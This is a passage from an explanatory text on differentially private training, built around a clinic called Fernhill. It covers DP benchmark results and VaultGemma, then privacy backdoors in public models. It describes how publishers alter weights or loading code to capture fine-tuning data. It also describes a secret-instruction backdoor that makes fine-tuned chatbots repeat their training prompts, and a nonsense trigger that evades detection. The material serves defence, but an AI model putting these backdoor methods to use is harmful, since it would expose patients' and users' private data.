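Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, supply this comparison. Tramèr and Kamath are among the authors. They used 224,316 chest X-rays (CheXpert) and a training set of 35,126 photographs of retinas (EyePACS), from which the model has to grade an eye disease that diabetes can cause. The table gives the best AUC they report for each kind of starting point at $\varepsilon=3$, multiplied by 100, so guessing gives 50:

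| Dataset | No public data | Public pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Chest X-rays | 82.2 | 82.0 |

The best models without public data used ScatterNet, a network with fixed, hand-designed filters that reduce how much the model has to learn. ImageNet pretraining raised the score on retinal images by more than 12 points, even though ImageNet has no category for eye disease. Public pretraining did not improve the score on X-rays at this setting, but it helped when $\varepsilon$ was larger. The largest CLIP-type model, without training on the medical images, scored 59.1 on X-rays and 50.7 on retinal images.

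Public pretraining can therefore help with specialised medical images, but success on CIFAR-10 doesn't predict when. The results on the two datasets may differ partly because the X-ray collection is about six times as large, so the noise matters less and the model depends less on pretraining. Two datasets aren't enough to confirm that.

Not all the techniques that had worked on CIFAR-10 carried over either. Larger batches and altered copies of images generally helped with X-rays, but not with retinal images. Mokhtari and colleagues now run a public leaderboard that separates results by $\varepsilon$ and by the public data used, so that a method can't appear better just because it started from a stronger public model.

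The results are moderately encouraging for Fernhill, whose 9,000 mole photographs are closer to the retina collection in size and, like it, are in colour. But Fernhill has only about a quarter as many images, so the noise would be harder to overcome. Even on retinas, the best private score at $\varepsilon=8$ was 80.8, compared with 83.6 for the same model trained without privacy and 95.1 for the best published non-private model. Most of the gap between 80.8 and 95.1 therefore comes from the choice of model and training method rather than from the noise.

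### Models too large for the user's device

The remaining objection is that people who use the finished model might have to send their own data to a company's server. Tramèr and colleagues raised this concern in 2022, because the best results then required very large public models. A private image classifier of the kind they discuss had over 250 million weights and needed over 100 billion calculations per image. The language models in the work on private fine-tuning were 100 to 10,000 times as large as MobileBERT, a 25-million-weight language model designed for phones.

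A company could then face a choice between two models of similar accuracy. It could fine-tune a large one with differential privacy and run it on a server, which protects the training records but exposes users' inputs. Or it could fine-tune a small one without differential privacy and run it on users' devices, which protects their inputs but exposes the training records.

This has become less of a problem as small models have improved, as stated in a later note to the paper. The paper's example may also overstate the problem, since 250 million weights take up only 1 GB at four bytes each. The secure hardware discussed in earlier sections is another possible solution, if users trust the server's processor. But the most capable language models still run on servers, and a company that wants their quality still has to collect its users' inputs.

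Fernhill's classifier already runs on a tablet, so the objection hardly applies to it. A differentially private version would suit tablets well, because the privacy guarantee for patients in the training data doesn't depend on hiding the weights from the clinic.

### Using less public data

An owner concerned that nobody has checked billions of web pages could use a smaller public dataset and check it. Bu and colleagues propose starting pretraining without privacy on a limited amount of public data, then continuing with DP-SGD on the rest of the data. This avoids adding noise early in training, when it does the most damage.

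Bu and colleagues' model, trained at $\varepsilon=8$ with 10% public data, reached 41.5% accuracy on ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories. After ordinary fine-tuning, it reached 55.7% on Places365, a dataset of scenes, and 60.0% on iNaturalist, a dataset of plants and animals. They describe these results as on par with ordinary pretraining. But the privacy guarantee for the other 90% of the data is weak at $\varepsilon=8$, and the public 10% has no protection, so someone still has to make sure it is harmless.

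Tramèr and colleagues suggest taking the public data from sources that volunteers edit closely, such as Wikipedia, or from people who have agreed to the use of their data. They leave open whether such data would be enough to train a useful model. They add that consent means little unless people understand the risk. Someone who agrees to share data "to help improve this product" may expect the developer to see it, but not other users.

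Pretraining images don't have to show anything real. Tang and colleagues pretrained a network on patterns generated by random processes, which involve no personal data, and set a record for private training on CIFAR-10 without public data. Mokhtari and colleagues tried this on retinal images, training only the last layer with $\varepsilon=1$. The network scored 61.6, compared with 59.8 for ScatterNet's fixed filters and 67.7 for ImageNet pretraining, so the artificial images provided only a small part of the benefit of real ones.

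### VaultGemma

Google took the more demanding approach of applying differential privacy to all of pretraining. In September 2025 it released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) call it the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. They trained it on the same data as the earlier Gemma 2 models, 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text.

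The training took 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, or about 53 trillion tokens in total. The huge batches kept the noise small relative to the sum of the clipped gradients. With $\sigma=0.614$ and a billion weights, the noise vector at each step had a length of about 19,400 times $C$, while the length of the summed gradients could reach about 518,000 times $C$.

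VaultGemma's guarantee is $\varepsilon\le2$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence. This is strong protection for a single sequence, but the guarantee is weaker for a document or person whose data appears in several sequences. Google split long documents over several sequences and included some documents up to seven times. Each copy counts separately, so for a sequence that appeared seven times, the standard bound is $\varepsilon=14$, and $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million. A phone number that appears on hundreds of web pages has practically no formal protection. Tramèr and colleagues raised this problem with earlier language models that protected single sentences.

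The practical test was more reassuring. Sinha and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even when they counted continuations that differed by up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had reproduced some of its training data.

The cost in ability was large:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
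|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a scene continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers compare VaultGemma's usefulness to that of models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. GPT-2, from 2019, still does clearly better than VaultGemma at choosing how a scene continues. Gemma 3 is newer than VaultGemma's training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole gap between Gemma 3 and VaultGemma.

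### Facts that private training can't teach

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real Wikipedia articles supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 50.3% for a Gemma 2 model trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but with twice as many weights. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, about the same as VaultGemma, even though all these Wikipedia articles were created after GPT-2's release and VaultGemma had probably trained on them.

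Private fine-tuning on top of an ordinary public model did less harm. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They found no significant change in its knowledge from pretraining, but it learned less from the new articles. On recent AI topics, the share of supported claims was 32.9% before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 33.8% and 31.6% after private fine-tuning with $\varepsilon=16$ and $\varepsilon=8$. Another language model judged whether each claim had support and often disagreed with human raters, so small differences are unreliable. The human raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

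Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a model can't both learn a fact from one record and behave almost as if that record had never been there. In a separate test with invented facts, ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-2 facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. Private fine-tuning with $\varepsilon$ at 13 or below failed to teach it even facts that appeared 60 times per pass. The private models made false claims in place of the facts they hadn't learned, which would be dangerous in a medical assistant.

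Fernhill's classifier loses less accuracy under differentially private training because it needs only patterns that thousands of photographs share. A chatbot can't learn what a particular referral letter said from this kind of training. Fernhill would have to let the chatbot look up the letter when a doctor asks, and protect the letter with the usual access controls.

For a language model that only has to learn the general style of referral letters, Fernhill could fine-tune VaultGemma with DP-SGD. Nothing Fernhill does afterwards can weaken the guarantee for Google's training data, and the fine-tuning adds a separate guarantee for the letters. If a text appears once in each dataset, the two values of $\varepsilon$ add, so 2 from pretraining and 3 from fine-tuning give 5. Fernhill would still have to trust Google's account of the pretraining, because differential privacy is a property of the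 training process and nobody can confirm it from the weights alone.

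## Public weights that carry private data or are altered to capture it

Differentially private fine-tuning limits what Fernhill's model reveals about Fernhill's patients, but it doesn't address the risks in the public weights Fernhill started from. Those weights may already contain other people's records. Their publisher may also have altered them to capture the data later used to fine-tune them.

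### Finding pretraining records through a fine-tuned model

Some companies never release their base model and only let customers query fine-tuned versions. In *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2024), Abascal, Wu and colleagues tested whether an attacker who can only query the fine-tuned model can tell which records were in the base model's training data.

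Most membership attacks look at the model's confidence in the record's correct label, but a fine-tuned model may not have that label. Suppose the base trained on a photograph of a dugong, and the fine-tuned model sorts pictures into 101 other categories. Having seen that photograph in pretraining made the model more confident that it showed an elephant or a platypus, and hardly changed its confidence in "scissors". The attack, TMI, therefore uses the whole list of probabilities:

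1. The attacker pretrains many models on random halves of a dataset like the base's, so that each record is in about half of them.
2. They fine-tune every model for the private model's task.
3. They send several flipped or cropped versions of one record to each model, and label the answers by whether that model's base had trained on the record.
4. They train a small classifier to tell the two groups of answers apart, and apply it to the private model's answers.

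Abascal and colleagues used 128 models and eight versions of each image, which gave the classifier 1,024 examples per record. The last two columns show the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Base's training data | Fine-tuned task | AUC | Through the fine-tuned model | By querying the base itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Everyday objects (Caltech 101) | 0.914 | 41.5% | 60.1% |
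| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100's broader categories | 0.777 | 16.1% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.684 | 8.0% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Pet breeds | 0.552 | 2.6% | 22.9% |

The pet models leaked least, but unlike the others, they had a task with little in common with the base model's, and the researchers retrained all their layers instead of only the last. Retraining more of the model does reduce the leak. When the researchers updated 96% of the weights in the Caltech models, the attack found 20.6% of members instead of 41.5%.

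They also attacked a public language model, Transformer-XL, after fine-tuning it to classify texts by topic, and identified 8.8% of members. I trust this result less. They lacked the resources to pretrain their own language models, so they trained one classifier on answers about all the test records. From their description, that classifier seems to have learned from the same records it was later tested on, including their correct labels.

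TMI requires numerical probabilities, knowledge of how the owner trained the model, and data resembling both training sets. An attacker who can download the base has no use for TMI, because querying the base directly works better. For example, an attacker interested in ImageNet's photographs can test ResNet-50 without involving Fernhill. The results matter more for companies that keep their base secret and assume that fine-tuning hides the base's training data.

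### Why private fine-tuning doesn't protect these people

The differential privacy guarantee compares two fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model. If someone's photograph was used in pretraining, it affects both runs equally, so the guarantee does not limit what the model reveals about that person.

Abascal and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of their CIFAR-100 models with differential privacy at a strict setting, $\varepsilon=0.5$. On the broader categories, the attack still identified 10.7% of the base model's training examples at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 16.1% without differential privacy. They attribute the small drop to the private models' lower accuracy.

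The guarantee can also mislead people whose records are in both datasets. In another test, about 1,000 images appeared in the pretraining data and again in the privately fine-tuned data. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, an attack with a 0.1% false-positive rate should find at most

$$e^{0.5}\times 0.1\%+0.001\%\approx 0.17\%$$

of the members. TMI found 2.5%, about 15 times as many. The proof is still correct, because removing an image from the fine-tuning data alone would leave it in the base, where the attack could still detect it. But a patient told that Fernhill trained with $\varepsilon=0.5$ would reasonably expect the limit to apply to them, whatever the base had seen.

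### Weights that store training examples

A malicious publisher can alter a base model to leak far more private data than an unaltered model would. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered public models so that fine-tuning writes individual training examples into the weights.

A training step changes a unit's weights in proportion to the input that activated it. Normally, thousands of inputs activate the same unit, so the changes they cause are mixed together. Feng and Tramèr altered some units so that very few inputs activate them, and the first input that activates a unit also switches it off. The unit's weights then hold a copy of that input until training ends. An attacker who knows the original weights can work out the input from the change.

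The owner has to download the altered model, add a new last layer and train all the weights on a classification task. The attacker then has to read the finished weights, as a clinic could from an unprotected tablet. Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples across several tasks, including recognisable grey versions of photographs from an image transformer and nearly perfect copies of questions from BERT. They didn't test LoRA.

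The altered models were less accurate than the originals, though a publisher could compensate by starting from a stronger model. The attack works best on tasks with many classes, because a unit usually fails to switch off if the model classifies the captured input correctly. The chance of a correct guess is about one divided by the number of classes, which is 1% for Caltech 101 but 17% for Fernhill's six diagnoses. In a transformer, a failed unit can ruin the whole model, and the owner would probably notice and start again.

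Feng and Tramèr could reconstruct an image through queries alone only from a small, simple network, and this took just under 10,000 queries. But they could determine with certainty whether the owner had trained on a record they had chosen before they released the model.

### Weights that make membership easier to detect

A separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024), describes an attack that recovers less but is easier to carry out. The publisher already has the records and wants to know which of them an owner will train on. For example, an insurer with a file of old referral letters could release a medical language model and wait for a company like Fernhill to fine-tune it.

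Before release, the publisher trains the model to have an unusually high or low loss on those records. Fine-tuning then moves the loss in one direction for records the owner uses and leaves it alone, or moves it the other way, for the rest. The attacker needs only the finished model's probabilities. The table shows the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Records | Base model | Unaltered base | Altered base |
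|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | CLIP | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| Personal details | GPT-Neo, 125 million weights | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Invented patients with rare diseases | ClinicalBERT | 2.4% | 93.3% |

After fine-tuning, the altered models were almost as accurate as the unaltered ones, so an owner wouldn't notice the change from their performance. The GPT-Neo figure is partly due to each set of personal details appearing ten times in the fine-tuning data. The alteration also exposed records that the publisher hadn't prepared for. The attack identified about two-thirds of such records that were in the training data, but an attacker needs a copy of a record to test whether it was included.

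The attack's success on the same personal details depended heavily on the owner's choices. It found 32.6% of members when the owner used LoRA, but only 4.9% with a version of LoRA that stores the public weights at 4-bit precision. Showing users the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens helped less, and the attack still found 44.8%.

### Stealing the prompts through a chatbot

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, showed that a model's publisher could recover prompts from fine-tuning data without seeing the fine-tuned model's weights or probabilities, or having any of the records beforehand. If Fernhill fine-tuned a chatbot on doctors' questions, the prompts would contain details about patients.

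The publisher trains the base model to repeat prompts from its own training data when given a secret instruction. After the owner fine-tunes the model on new prompts, it repeats those too when given the instruction. The publisher later sends the instruction to the owner's chatbot and collects the replies.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. Without knowing anything about the private dataset, they recovered up to 76.3% of its prompts word for word by asking for prompts that began with common words such as "What" and "Write". They collected 2,000 replies for each of up to 300 words, or up to 600,000 in total. They recovered 94.9% when they had a complete list of the opening words and collected a million replies, 200 for every prompt in the dataset. Because the attack takes so many queries, an owner who monitors or limits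 them could make the theft harder. The attacker also has to separate the real prompts from invented ones in the replies.

The attack works because several popular fine-tuning tools by default train the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers. An owner can choose to train only on the answers, which should remove most of what this attack relies on, though an attacker might adapt it to steal the answers instead. Training for longer doesn't remove the backdoor, and it generally made the stolen prompts more accurate.

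### Hostile code and poisoned contributions

Later attacks can hide in a model's code instead of altering its weights. Many public models come with program files that the owner has to run to load the model. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hid an attack in these files and recovered over 98% of the secrets (such as passwords for online services) that they had planted in three fine-tuning datasets. Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none of them, because the secrets were random strings, which don't follow predictable opening words.

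Four standard security scanners found nothing wrong with the code. Language models reviewed it 30 times, 20 with Gemini 3 Pro and ten with GPT-5.6 Sol, and classified it as unusual but harmless engineering each time. According to Li and colleagues' survey, nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run the publisher's code.

Attackers can steal private data even when the base model's publisher is trustworthy. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies attackers who contribute poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data.

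All these thefts are laboratory demonstrations in which the researchers played both attacker and victim and used public or invented records. They don't show whether anyone has stolen data from a real company this way, and a theft through queries might look like ordinary use. Real fine-tuning data can contain valuable secrets. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by South Korea's privacy regulator that the company ScatterLab had trained on private chats containing names, phone numbers and addresses. That case concerned the company's own use of the data, not a theft through an altered base model.

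### What an owner can check

Wen and colleagues recommend that publishers release checksums and that users insist on them. This makes it harder to pass off an altered copy as a well-known model. A digital signature also shows who published the file but, like a checksum, can't rule out tampering by the publisher. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), Hugging Face offers signing and automatic scanning, but few publishers use them, and no common standard exists for checking models across platforms.

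The same survey describes malicious weight files on public hubs that use pickle, an older file format, to run code on the user's computer. The newer safetensors format prevents this, but the weights it stores can still make a model behave maliciously. Statistical tests of a model's origin don't help much either, because an altered copy of a well-known model does derive from that model.

Owners can also test the model's behaviour for signs of a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues asked an altered Qwen model for its training prompts without using the wording of the secret instruction. This recovered 26.7% of the prompts, compared with 4.6% from an unaltered model, which was enough to suggest a backdoor. But when they built another version with a string of nonsense as the secret instruction, the ordinary request recovered only 6.2% of the prompts, while the nonsense recovered 35.9%. A publisher can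 therefore evade this test by choosing a nonsense instruction.

### What differential privacy still guarantees

A differential privacy guarantee for the fine-tuning data holds for any starting weights that don't already contain the records. The previous section's limits on membership attacks therefore apply even if the publisher altered the model maliciously.

Owners who accept a large $\varepsilon$ in differentially private training count on ordinary attacks falling short of the theoretical limit on leakage. A maliciously altered pretrained model removes that gap. Feng and Tramèr altered an image network so that a membership attack using only the finished model's answers came close to the limit. An owner who doesn't trust the pretrained model's publisher therefore has little protection at $\varepsilon=8$.

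Stealing whole prompts is much harder than detecting membership. In Zhang and colleagues' test on mathematics problems, private fine-tuning at $\varepsilon=100$ cut the average share of a stolen prompt that matched a real one from 50.9% to 1.3%, even though that value gives almost no formal privacy guarantee. But it also cut the model's accuracy from 14.0% to 4.6%, and to 2.2% at $\varepsilon=8$. Training settings better suited to privacy might reduce that loss.

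The guarantee also depends on the training code. Li and colleagues' attack recovered nothing at $\varepsilon=4$, but they point out that malicious model code could detect the privacy protection and switch it off. Fernhill should therefore choose a base model that runs on a standard library's code and not run any program files that come with the weights.
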